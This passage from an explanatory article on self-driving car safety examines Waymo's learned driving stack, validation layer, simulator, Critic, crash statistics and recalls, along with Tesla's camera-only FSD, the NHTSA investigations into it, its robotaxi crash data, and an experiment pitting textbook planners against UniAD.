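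The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as "teachers" and trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, a process called distillation. The company says this retains the teachers' superior performance, but a student could score well on average and still do worse than its teacher in rare scenes.

### A validation layer that uses AI

Thirumalai writes that a separate onboard validation layer checks every proposed path against hard physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. The layer acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. It is a guard in form, and he calls it non-negotiable for driverless service at scale.

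However, he also calls the layer "AI-based". It uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is not a purely hand-written constraint. A constraint guarantees something only if the software can tell whether a path is allowed. Some limits can be checked with simple arithmetic, such as whether the tyres can hold the road at a certain speed on a certain curve, but others take judgement. To apply the law on school buses, the software has to recognise a school bus, detect its flashing lights and extended stop arm, and work out whether the law applies to the car's own lane. A learned component can get any of these judgements wrong, and the rule then offers no protection.

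Waymo describes the layer as independent, but its 2025 post lists signals for validating paths among the outputs of the World Decoder, which also proposes those paths. If the layer also takes its list of objects from the shared encoder, it will also miss any pedestrian the encoder misses. The layer's value therefore depends more on how much its inputs overlap with the planner's than on whether it runs as separate software.

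### Simulated driving and an automated critic

Waymo trains and tests its models in closed-loop simulation, where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. In February 2026, it introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates such simulations (Waymo, 2026). "World model" can also mean the picture of its surroundings that a car builds as it drives, but Waymo's is a simulator used away from the road.

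Waymo's world model is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so Waymo's model can depict events that the company's fleet has never recorded, including a tornado and an elephant in the road. Further training enabled the model to generate matching lidar data. Waymo does not mention radar among the outputs, although its cars rely on radar when rain or fog obscures the cameras.

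Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change the car's own actions, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. Or they can describe a change, such as snow or nightfall, in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there.

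Simulation supplies rare examples for training, and in principle it also lets developers estimate risk without waiting for accidents. If *f* is how often a hazard occurs per mile and *p* is the probability that the car fails to handle it safely, the hazard adds *f* × *p* failures per mile. Suppose a car meets a hazard once in 100 million miles and fails in 10 percent of simulated versions. That hazard adds one failure per billion miles, and summing over all hazards gives the total. The estimate depends on the simulator's realism and the assumed frequencies, and it omits any hazard that nobody simulated. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with its announcement.

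One of Waymo's demonstrations showed a simulated suburban cul-de-sac under flood water, with furniture floating in it. In April, a Waymo car drove into flood water on a 40 mph road. Being able to simulate floods evidently did not ensure that the car would respond properly to one on a faster road. Developers still have to decide what the car should do in a simulated scene and check that it has learned to do it. The depth of the water, which determines whether the road is passable, also can't be seen from the surface.

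A third system, the Critic, reviews real and simulated driving for traffic violations, unsafe behaviour and uncomfortable braking. When it flags a poor decision on the road, Waymo generates better alternatives and adds them to the training data. Engineers then test the retrained models in simulation, where the Critic checks the correction, and Waymo releases the models only if they pass its safety process. The loop resembles DAgger, except that software does much of what a human expert does in DAgger.

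Thirumalai presents the Critic as a way to keep the driving system from evaluating its own driving. Yet Waymo adapts the driving models, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model represents a kind of lane closure incorrectly, the simulator may depict it unrealistically and the Critic may fail to flag the car's mistake. Human review and reports from outside the company are therefore important, because they do not share the model's errors.

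### The safety record

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of an average human driver over the same distance in the cities where it operates. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports the results for more than 170 million "rider-only" miles, driven without a human driver, up to December 2025. Waymo's cars had between 82 and 92 percent fewer crashes, depending on whether the category was crashes that set off an airbag, injured anybody, or caused serious injury or worse. In its December 2025 post, the company claimed a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries.

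Percentage reductions are less certain for rare crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would have had 25 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 2. The reduction is 92 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 99 percent, because chance could easily have produced one crash or five instead of two. If human drivers would have had 1,000 milder crashes and the robotaxis had 180, the reduction is 82 percent and the interval is only about 79 to 85 percent. Both intervals are calculated as if the human figure were exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

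The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or asleep, so beating it does not show that a robotaxi drives better than an attentive person. Police records miss many minor crashes, which makes the human crash rate look lower than it is. If Waymo suspends service in dangerous weather, a fair comparison would leave out human driving in the same weather.

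Robotaxis also often travel with nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. This lowers the robotaxis' injury rate without any improvement in driving. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers. A test driver may have been aboard for some of the rest. The airbag-crash rate is less affected because it depends more on the force of the impact.

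Waymo made these comparisons itself. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) separately analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles nevertheless tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The newspaper's analysis supports the claim that Waymo's cars have improved, but not the broader claim that they outperform people. None of these objections obviously accounts for a reduction as large as 82 percent, so the record is still good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on the roads where they have mostly driven.

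### How many miles would show that the cars save lives

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so estimating their rate takes far more miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND set out the calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *r*, a developer needs enough miles without a death to bring this probability down to 5 percent, which means at least ln(20)/*r* miles, or about 3/*r*.

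Human driving in the United States results in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million. Driving 200 million miles without a death would rule out only rates above 1.5 per 100 million, so the fleet's rate could still be worse than the human average.

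The zero-failure rule applies only if no death has occurred, and somebody has to decide beforehand whether to count deaths that another driver caused. If one death is counted, the required distance rises from 250 million miles to about 395 million. Showing that the cars are ten times safer than people would require 2.5 billion miles without a death, which would take almost ten years at 5 million miles a week.

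Software updates complicate the count, since the calculation assumes that one unchanging system drove all the miles. Waymo's school bus defect, for example, appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, so the tens of millions of miles driven before then were no evidence that the new release was free of it. Starting from zero after every release would be too strict, because most of the behaviour carries over. But how much the old miles should count depends on how well the engineers understand what they changed, which is hard to establish for a large trained model.

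The miles must also be driven in the conditions being assessed. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in 2025, so its total reflects mostly other roads. Failures in a fleet are also not independent. Unlike human drivers, thousands of robotaxis run the same software and can make the same mistake at the same time.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so developers can learn from them sooner. If the two rise and fall together, a large reduction in serious injuries implies fewer deaths. This inference is weaker for a learned system, because it may have rare failures that are unusually deadly, such as driving at speed among road workers.

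### What the recalls reveal

Waymo has issued recalls for several defects. Because it owns all the cars, a recall usually means updating software or restricting service. The number of vehicles recalled includes every one that ran the affected system, whether or not it malfunctioned.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Slowed or stopped, then passed a bus that still had its stop arm out | New software |
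| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water on faster roads but did not stop | Limits based on weather and maps, with a final remedy to follow |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones and drove at speed | Suspension of freeway driving, then new software |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer who had stopped the car | New software |
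| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | Suspension of freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow |

**School buses.** In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the problem to the August release, which changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, and it had not caused this problem before. After the release, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on.

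The cars had already begun to yield to the bus, so missing sensor data does not explain the error. It arose when a change in prediction interacted with an existing priority, and tests of either one alone could have missed it. Waymo does not specify whether the change involved new training data. The fix adjusted the priorities so that staying put for a school bus outweighed keeping out of the way. This resembles correcting a rule more than collecting more examples.

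Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and the company finished updating the cars on 17 November. Between those dates, it received 12 citations for the behaviour, though no collision resulted. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations under review came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The later violations suggest that the original diagnosis was incomplete or that more than one fault caused the same behaviour.

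Waymo says its validation layer checks paths against traffic law. Either that layer had no adequate check for stopped school buses, or the check failed to reject the paths the cars took past them.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected the water, recognised that it might be impassable, and carried on at reduced speed. The car had therefore perceived much of what it needed to, but responded wrongly. Waymo's account doesn't make clear whether better training or an explicit rule would have prevented the failure.

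Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the ODD. On the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to exclude places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This was quick because it didn't require retraining and retesting a model. But the restriction depends on predicting where floods will occur, and in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. NHTSA has told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

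**Manual traffic control.** On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. The way ahead looked clear, and the car pulled out and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The car had recognized and followed the officer's instruction, but nothing in its driving system made it keep following the instruction once the officer was out of view, and neither lidar nor radar can correct that.

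An explicit rule could require a car to wait until a traffic officer waves it on, but engineers would also have to specify what the car should do if the officer leaves. Waymo chose a software update and completed it on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving, improved the cars' awareness of closures, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes these cases to a failure to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway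 hazards, or both.

Roadworks are common enough to appear in the data, but their layouts vary a great deal, and a car may have to combine signs, cones and the behaviour of other traffic to work out which lanes are open. The June remedy addressed both causes by improving recognition, which for a learned system probably involved retraining, and by ranking construction zones higher among the hazards. It also made the cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in such a zone, a simple precaution that works even if recognition is uncertain. Outside the driving software, Waymo improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help.

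Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but AutoSpies reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states. The incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not contradict Waymo's crash statistics, but those statistics do not measure how close a car came to a road worker.

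In California, the restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The regulator wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel who are ready to take over, which lets it collect more examples of closed lanes.

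## Tesla: learned driving with cameras alone

Tesla sells a driving system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The car steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions on the way to a chosen destination, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Since June 2025, Tesla has also used FSD software in robotaxis. Both the customer cars and the robotaxis use cameras without lidar or radar, and an end-to-end model trained on data from a very large fleet of customers' cars.

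### Why Tesla chose cameras and a large fleet

In a post in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla wrote that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years, while its global fleet covers that distance every 3.5 minutes. The company concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare.

That rate comes to about 75 billion miles a year, mostly with people driving. A hazard that a car meets once per billion miles would occur about 75 times a year across the fleet. If there were 1,000 different hazards this rare, Tesla's cars would very probably encounter them all within a year, whereas a fleet that recorded 200 million miles would miss most of them. But an encounter helps only if the camera captures the hazard, Tesla selects the recording, and the model learns the right response from it.

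Cost is another reason. Nebot and Berrio Perez report Tesla's claim that cameras with enough training data can match or beat sensor fusion at a fraction of the hardware cost. They put the cost of Waymo's hardware at roughly ten times that of a comparable Tesla. Because its sensors are cheap, Tesla can also fit them to every car it sells.

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who said at the time that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He added that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be able to as well.

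In the textbook formula for weighting sensors, adding a second sensor never makes the estimate worse if its errors are known and independent. Musk's argument therefore holds only if the radar's errors are hard to predict. This is plausible for older car radars, which measure angles coarsely and can mistake a bridge over the road for a stopped vehicle, but better radar weakens the argument. Musk later conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with vision would beat vision alone, though he maintained that no satisfactory radar was available, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek.

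The comparison with human eyes suggests that a car could use images alone to drive about as well as a person. It doesn't show that cameras are enough to drive much better than a person, especially in fog, where people also crash.

### How developers select the fleet's data

At an average of 30 mph, 75 billion miles is 2.5 billion hours of driving, recorded by several cameras at once. Nobody could upload and train on all of it, so Tesla's advantage depends on how it selects recordings.

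Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual process for training large driving models, with Tesla as a leading example. Developers first select recordings of good human driving for the model to imitate. They then train it on difficult cases, using software to search for moments when a driver corrected the system, the model was uncertain, or its plan differed from what a skilled driver did.

Before release, Tesla can run the new model on fleet recordings and score the paths it proposes. This is called shadow mode because the model plans but does not drive. It exposes the model to a huge variety of real scenes at no risk, but it is not a closed-loop test.

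The search can also miss cases. If glare hides a stopped car, the model may classify the road as clear with high confidence, and the driver may not intervene until the last moment, if at all. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In July 2026, it asked Tesla how many of the training examples for its poor-visibility detector contained fog, glare or airborne dust.

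### Learning the whole task and using one kind of sensor

Tesla's system learns the whole driving task and uses only cameras. People often treat these as a single choice, but Tesla made them about three years apart. It began removing radar in 2021, when its software still contained thousands of lines of hand-written driving rules. Version 12 of the software replaced those rules with a single neural network in 2024.

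| | Cameras only | Cameras with radar or lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Many hand-written driving rules | Tesla, 2021 to 2024 | Tesla before 2021 |
| Mostly learned driving | Tesla since version 12 | Waymo |

Nebot and Berrio Perez note that some end-to-end models take radar and lidar data as input. Objections to end-to-end training, such as those from the supplier Mobileye, therefore apply whatever sensors the car has. Lidar also did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. In *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, Weißenberg (2026) points out that neither Tesla's cars nor those of its sensor-fusion rivals reliably recognise unusual scenarios.

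### What more examples cannot restore

Suppose a camera produces the same image of a foggy road whether or not a car has stopped 100 metres ahead. A model given only this image will be wrong in one of the two cases, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

Usually the images differ a little. Let *P* be the distribution of images when the stopped car is there, and *Q* the distribution when the road is empty. A model reports a car for some set of images *A*. Its miss rate is 1 − *P*(*A*), its false-alarm rate is *Q*(*A*), and the two add up to 1 − [*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)]. If τ is the largest value that *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) can take for any set of images, then:

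miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − τ

τ ranges from 0, when the two kinds of image are indistinguishable and no model can do better than guessing, to 1, when they never overlap and a perfect model is possible. Training helps the model find the best set *A*, but only a different sensor or camera setting, or a shorter distance, can change τ.

In fog, scattered light reduces the contrast between an object and its background to about *e*^(−3*x*/*m*) of its original value, where *x* is the distance to the object and *m* is the visibility, the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains. When visibility is 50 metres, a dark car 100 metres away keeps only about 0.25 percent of its contrast. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, each about 0.4 percent of the range, so the car may not change a pixel by even one level.

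However, a model can learn to recognise fog and slow down. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at about 52 mph can stop within 50 metres. If the car relies on a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, it must be travelling at about 32 mph or less to stop in that distance.

If glare from the sun pushes a pixel to its maximum value, the pixel gives the same reading whether the camera is facing a lorry or open road. A shorter exposure can prevent this, but it darkens the rest of the image. A model can also use earlier frames, but these won't show a hazard that appeared after the glare began.

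In darkness, few photons reach each pixel, and their number varies randomly by roughly the square root of the average. With an average of 100 photons, the variation is 10 percent, enough to hide a coat that is only 5 percent brighter than the background. Combining 25 frames reduces the variation to 2 percent if the software can align them, which a network can learn to do. Headlights also help, and NHTSA's July letter treats ordinary darkness as a condition they may be able to overcome. Darkness is therefore a weaker objection to cameras than dense fog.

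Lidar provides its own light, so it works well at night, but fog scatters its pulses too. Jalopnik's claim that these conditions have little effect on radar or lidar is reasonable for radar but overstates how well lidar works in fog.

Tesla's main technical reply is "direct photon counting", which the company claimed in April 2025 stops glare from degrading camera performance. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw brightness readings instead of a processed image. This could recover detail that processing discards, including faint contrast in fog, but not detail lost because a pixel was saturated or light never reached the lens. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the feature or which cars had it.

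When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has asked Tesla whether his claim is accurate.

### NHTSA's two investigations

| | Reduced visibility | Traffic-law violations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 7 October 2025 |
| Vehicles | 2,410,002, later 3,203,754 | 2,882,566 |
| Crashes cited | 4, later 9, one of them fatal | 14, with 23 people injured |
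| Stage in late 2026 | Engineering analysis | Preliminary evaluation |

The visibility investigation concerns the software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that reduced visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

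Tesla began developing an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In 2024, Tesla also changed the warning for degraded FSD from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why.

The fatal crash happened before Tesla released version 12, so it is not evidence against the end-to-end model. It is still relevant to camera-only driving, which Tesla had already adopted.

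NHTSA upgraded the investigation on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which Chakraborty (2026) describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. In July, NHTSA demanded records related to a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document's contents are not public. The analysis was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

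NHTSA's traffic-law investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, most of which involved running red lights or entering lanes for oncoming traffic. In six crashes, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered a junction against a red light, in some cases after stopping completely. Radar and lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so adding them would not fix the red-light violations.

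Several of the incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suspect that the problem was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there, but that does not show whether the same error could occur at other junctions with a similar layout. The investigation appears to have remained at the preliminary stage since NHTSA sent its letter *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that December.

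### The robotaxi service

Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, with a safety monitor in the passenger seat and staff who could intervene remotely. It began offering rides without a monitor in January 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). On 3 September it put a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service there. NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified the Cybercabs (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

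By December, the Austin service was expanding into the northern suburbs, and Cybercabs were operating in Dallas and due to start in Miami. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* describes the driverless service as confined to mapped-out areas with slow surface streets and no highways. Although Tesla's driving is learned, the service still depends on a narrow operational design domain (ODD).

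The published mileage depends on what Tesla counts:

| Announced in 2026 | Distance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| July | 380,000 miles | Driving without a monitor |
| September | 1 million miles | Driving without a monitor |
| October | 3.11 million miles | Driverless miles from January to mid-October |
| December | 10 million miles | "Autonomous" miles, possibly including supervised ones |

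Compton (2026) reported the July figure in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, and James (2026) reported the September figure in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not explain what its December total included.

By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. EVXL compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. By that comparison, the robotaxis crash almost nine times as often. Electrek estimates that people crash about every 200,000 miles if unreported crashes are included, which reduces the ratio to about 3.5. Even that may be unfair to Tesla, because its reports include very light contact, such as backing into a pole at 1 mph. However, a monitor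 whose job was to prevent crashes was aboard for many of the miles.

By the autumn there were 43 crash reports. AutoGuide puts the median speed before the crash at 1 mph, and some of the robotaxis were stationary when another vehicle hit them. In five cases a remote operator had taken control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. One operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Such crashes are weak evidence of how well the model drives, but its reliance on remote operators is part of the service's record. Tesla does not disclose how often operators intervene. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the car but had not driven it.

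Tesla reported no injuries in its 3.11 million driverless miles. By the same rule as for deaths, this excludes only rates above about one injury crash per million miles. Human drivers have about two police-reported crashes per million miles, and most of those injure nobody, so Tesla has not yet shown that its robotaxis injure people less often than human drivers do. The period also leaves out a July 2025 crash. Tesla added to its report five months later that this crash had caused minor injuries and a hospitalisation.

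NHTSA has also received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools, and it opened a review in October (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three videos, and NHTSA must decide whether to grant the request for an investigation.

### Why the published crash rates are not comparable

Tesla publishes much larger figures for its customers' cars. In February 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD engaged, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Comparing this record with that of a driverless service would be a mistake.

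The main reason is that a human supervises the software, so the published rate measures the car and driver together. If the software alone would cause *e* crashes per mile, and the driver prevents a fraction *c* of them, the observed rate is *e*(1 − *c*). One crash per 5.3 million miles is consistent with software that would crash every 530,000 miles if drivers prevent 90 percent of crashes, or every 53,000 miles if they prevent 99 percent. Some drivers may also pay less attention because the car usually drives well.

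Crash rates also depend on the mix of roads. Highways have fewer junctions and no pedestrians, so cars travel further between crashes there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that FSD crashes once per 8 million miles on highways and once per 2 million elsewhere. With 36 percent of its miles off highways, it would average one crash per 3.8 million miles. A robotaxi that used only city streets would crash almost twice as often with the same software. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's newsletter, finds that the non-highway share in Tesla's reports rose from 36 percent in November 2025 to 42 percent the following October, so Tesla's rates are not fully comparable over time.

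The definitions of a crash also differ. Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag deploys, and includes crashes up to five seconds after the driver takes over, according to TeslaMagz. Tesla published no injury rates in November 2025 (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*), although Waymo publishes them.

It can be hard to tell whether the software caused a crash. In June 2026, a Tesla driver in Texas killed a woman in her home, and local authorities initially reported that the driver-assistance system was engaged. Federal investigators found that he had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Engadget, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three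 other deadly crashes from federal records so heavily redacted that the public can learn little about the cause.

The result also depends on which human drivers FSD is compared with. According to TeslaMagz, Tesla's figures are about 699,000 miles per major collision for the average US driver and 2.3 million for people driving Teslas manually with the safety features on. At about 5 million miles, FSD looks seven times better than the average driver but only about twice as good as the manually driven Teslas. Much of the larger ratio reflects who drives Teslas, where they drive, and how new and well equipped the cars are. Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average US car in the comparison is more than 12 years old. Tesla acknowledges that differences in reporting and fleets may skew the US average.

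Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard gives a narrower comparison, between highway lane changes with FSD and those made by people driving Teslas with active safety features. Tesla claims 99 percent fewer minor collisions with FSD. This comparison is better matched for vehicle and road, but a person was still supervising FSD.

A fair comparison with Waymo would use only driverless miles on similar streets and count the same kinds of crashes. Tesla's 3.11 million miles are less than 2 percent of the distance Waymo has covered.

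## An experiment: hand-written planners against a learned one

Waymo's and Tesla's crash records cannot show how much a learned planner contributes to safety, because the two fleets also differ in sensors, maps, roads and supervision. An experiment that changes only the planner can isolate its effect. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, a November 2026 preprint by Andreas Look of Coburg University in Germany, reports such an experiment on UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model. Look replaced UniAD's learned planner with sixteen hand-written ones built from textbook methods, one of which dates from 1968. In simulated driving, nine of the sixteen scored higher than the learned planner.

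### Changing only the planner

UniAD is a single network with modules that track objects, map the road, forecast how other road users will move and predict which areas they will occupy. A learned planner then uses the modules' internal features to propose a path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls UniAD a turning point because its developers organised all these tasks around the final plan. The UniAD paper won a best-paper award at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in 2023. But *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD's developers had tested it only in open loop, by comparing its plans with recordings of human driving.

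Look froze UniAD's weights, so its perception stayed the same throughout. In each cycle, a textbook planner reads the tracked objects, their forecast movements over the next six seconds, the predicted road area, the car's own motion, and a command to go left, right or straight on. The planner has no high-definition map. Like UniAD's planner, it returns six points half a second apart, and the same controller steers the car along them. Differences in driving between planners therefore cannot come from the perception network or the controller.

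UniAD's learned planner uses internal features, which can carry more detail than the list of objects the hand-written planners use. A separate hand-written optimiser also pushes the learned planner's path away from areas that other road users are likely to occupy. The experiment therefore compares complete textbook planners with a learned planner that has a hand-written correction.

### How the best textbook planner works

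Each textbook planner first finds a path, then determines how fast to drive along it and how far to depart from it. Look implemented four methods for each of these two stages, giving sixteen combinations. The best was a path search called hybrid A\* followed by trajectory optimisation.

Suppose a car is standing 20 metres ahead. The planner first chooses a goal. It draws a fan of curves from its own position, discards those that turn the wrong way for the navigation command, and keeps the one that stays longest on the predicted road. The goal is a point on this curve just beyond the distance it can cover in three seconds.

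Ordinary A\* finds a short path to a goal across a grid. For each partial path, it adds the length so far, *g*, to an estimate of the remaining length, *h*, and always extends the path with the lowest *g* + *h*. If *h* never overestimates, the path it returns is the shortest on the grid. But that path may have corners too sharp for a car, so Hybrid A\* searches over headings as well as positions. It extends each path with short arcs that the car can steer, and checks the car's whole outline against the obstacles. The standing car blocks some of these arcs, so the search finds a way around it.

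This search treats stationary objects as obstacles, except for a stopped vehicle centred in the car's own lane and facing along it. That vehicle may only be waiting in traffic, so the planner leaves it to the second stage.

The second stage plans three seconds of motion with a simple model of a car:

d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos θ, d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin θ, dθ/d*t* = *v* tan δ / *L*, d*v*/d*t* = *a*

Here *x* and *y* give the position, θ the heading, *v* the speed and *L* the distance between the axles. The planner chooses the steering angle δ and the acceleration *a* at each step to minimise a total cost. The cost rises with discomfort, deviation from the target speed or the path, and closeness to other road users or the road edge. The planner compares its own position at each moment with a moving vehicle's forecast position at the same moment, so it can plan to pass through a place that an oncoming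 car will have left by then.

Passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right may both be good plans, but a plan halfway between them hits the obstacle. The optimiser only improves the guess it starts from, so it could get stuck on a poor option. Look therefore runs it from several guesses: the original path, copies shifted to each side, and a plan that brakes. Look then uses the best-scoring result that avoids a collision.

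In Look's example of a stationary car, UniAD's planner kept going and hit it after four seconds, while the textbook planner passed it on the left. Engineers can inspect each term in the textbook planner's cost function to see why it chose one path over another. But this doesn't prove the path is safe, because the planner checks for collisions using perception and forecasts that may be wrong. Look also set the weights and clearance margins by random search on training scenes, so the textbook planner depends partly on data.

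### Driving through reconstructed streets

The main test used HUGSIM, a simulator that Zhou, Lin and colleagues built from recordings of real streets (*HUGSIM*, 2024). It represents each street as millions of small, translucent 3D blobs, which software can render from a new position. When the planner moves the car, the simulator generates the images the car's cameras would record there. This makes the test closed-loop with perception included, unlike Gigaflow's tests.

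The 436 scenarios fall into four tiers. The easy tier has no extra vehicles, while the medium and hard tiers contain many stationary, slow and oncoming cars. In the extreme tier, most of the added cars steer toward the vehicle under test. Each of these cars generates many feasible paths, predicts where its target will be, and takes a path that comes close to the target without hitting other road users. It updates this path as the target moves.

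Each moment of driving receives a score, with weights that *MORE* (2026) sets out:

score at time *t* = *N* × *D* × (5*T* + 2*C*)/7

*N* falls if the car collides, *D* if it leaves the drivable area, *T* if a collision is close, and *C* if the ride is uncomfortable. HUGSIM averages this score over the run and multiplies it by the fraction of the route completed. A car that averages 90 out of 100 but crashes after 40 percent of the route therefore scores 36, and one that never moves scores 0.

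UniAD's planner scored 32.0. In a separate evaluation in *WA-JEPA* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), UniAD averaged 32.1 across the four equally weighted tiers, so Look does not seem to have put it at a disadvantage. Hybrid A\* with trajectory optimisation scored 41.8, and a random-sampling path search with the same optimisation scored 41.0.

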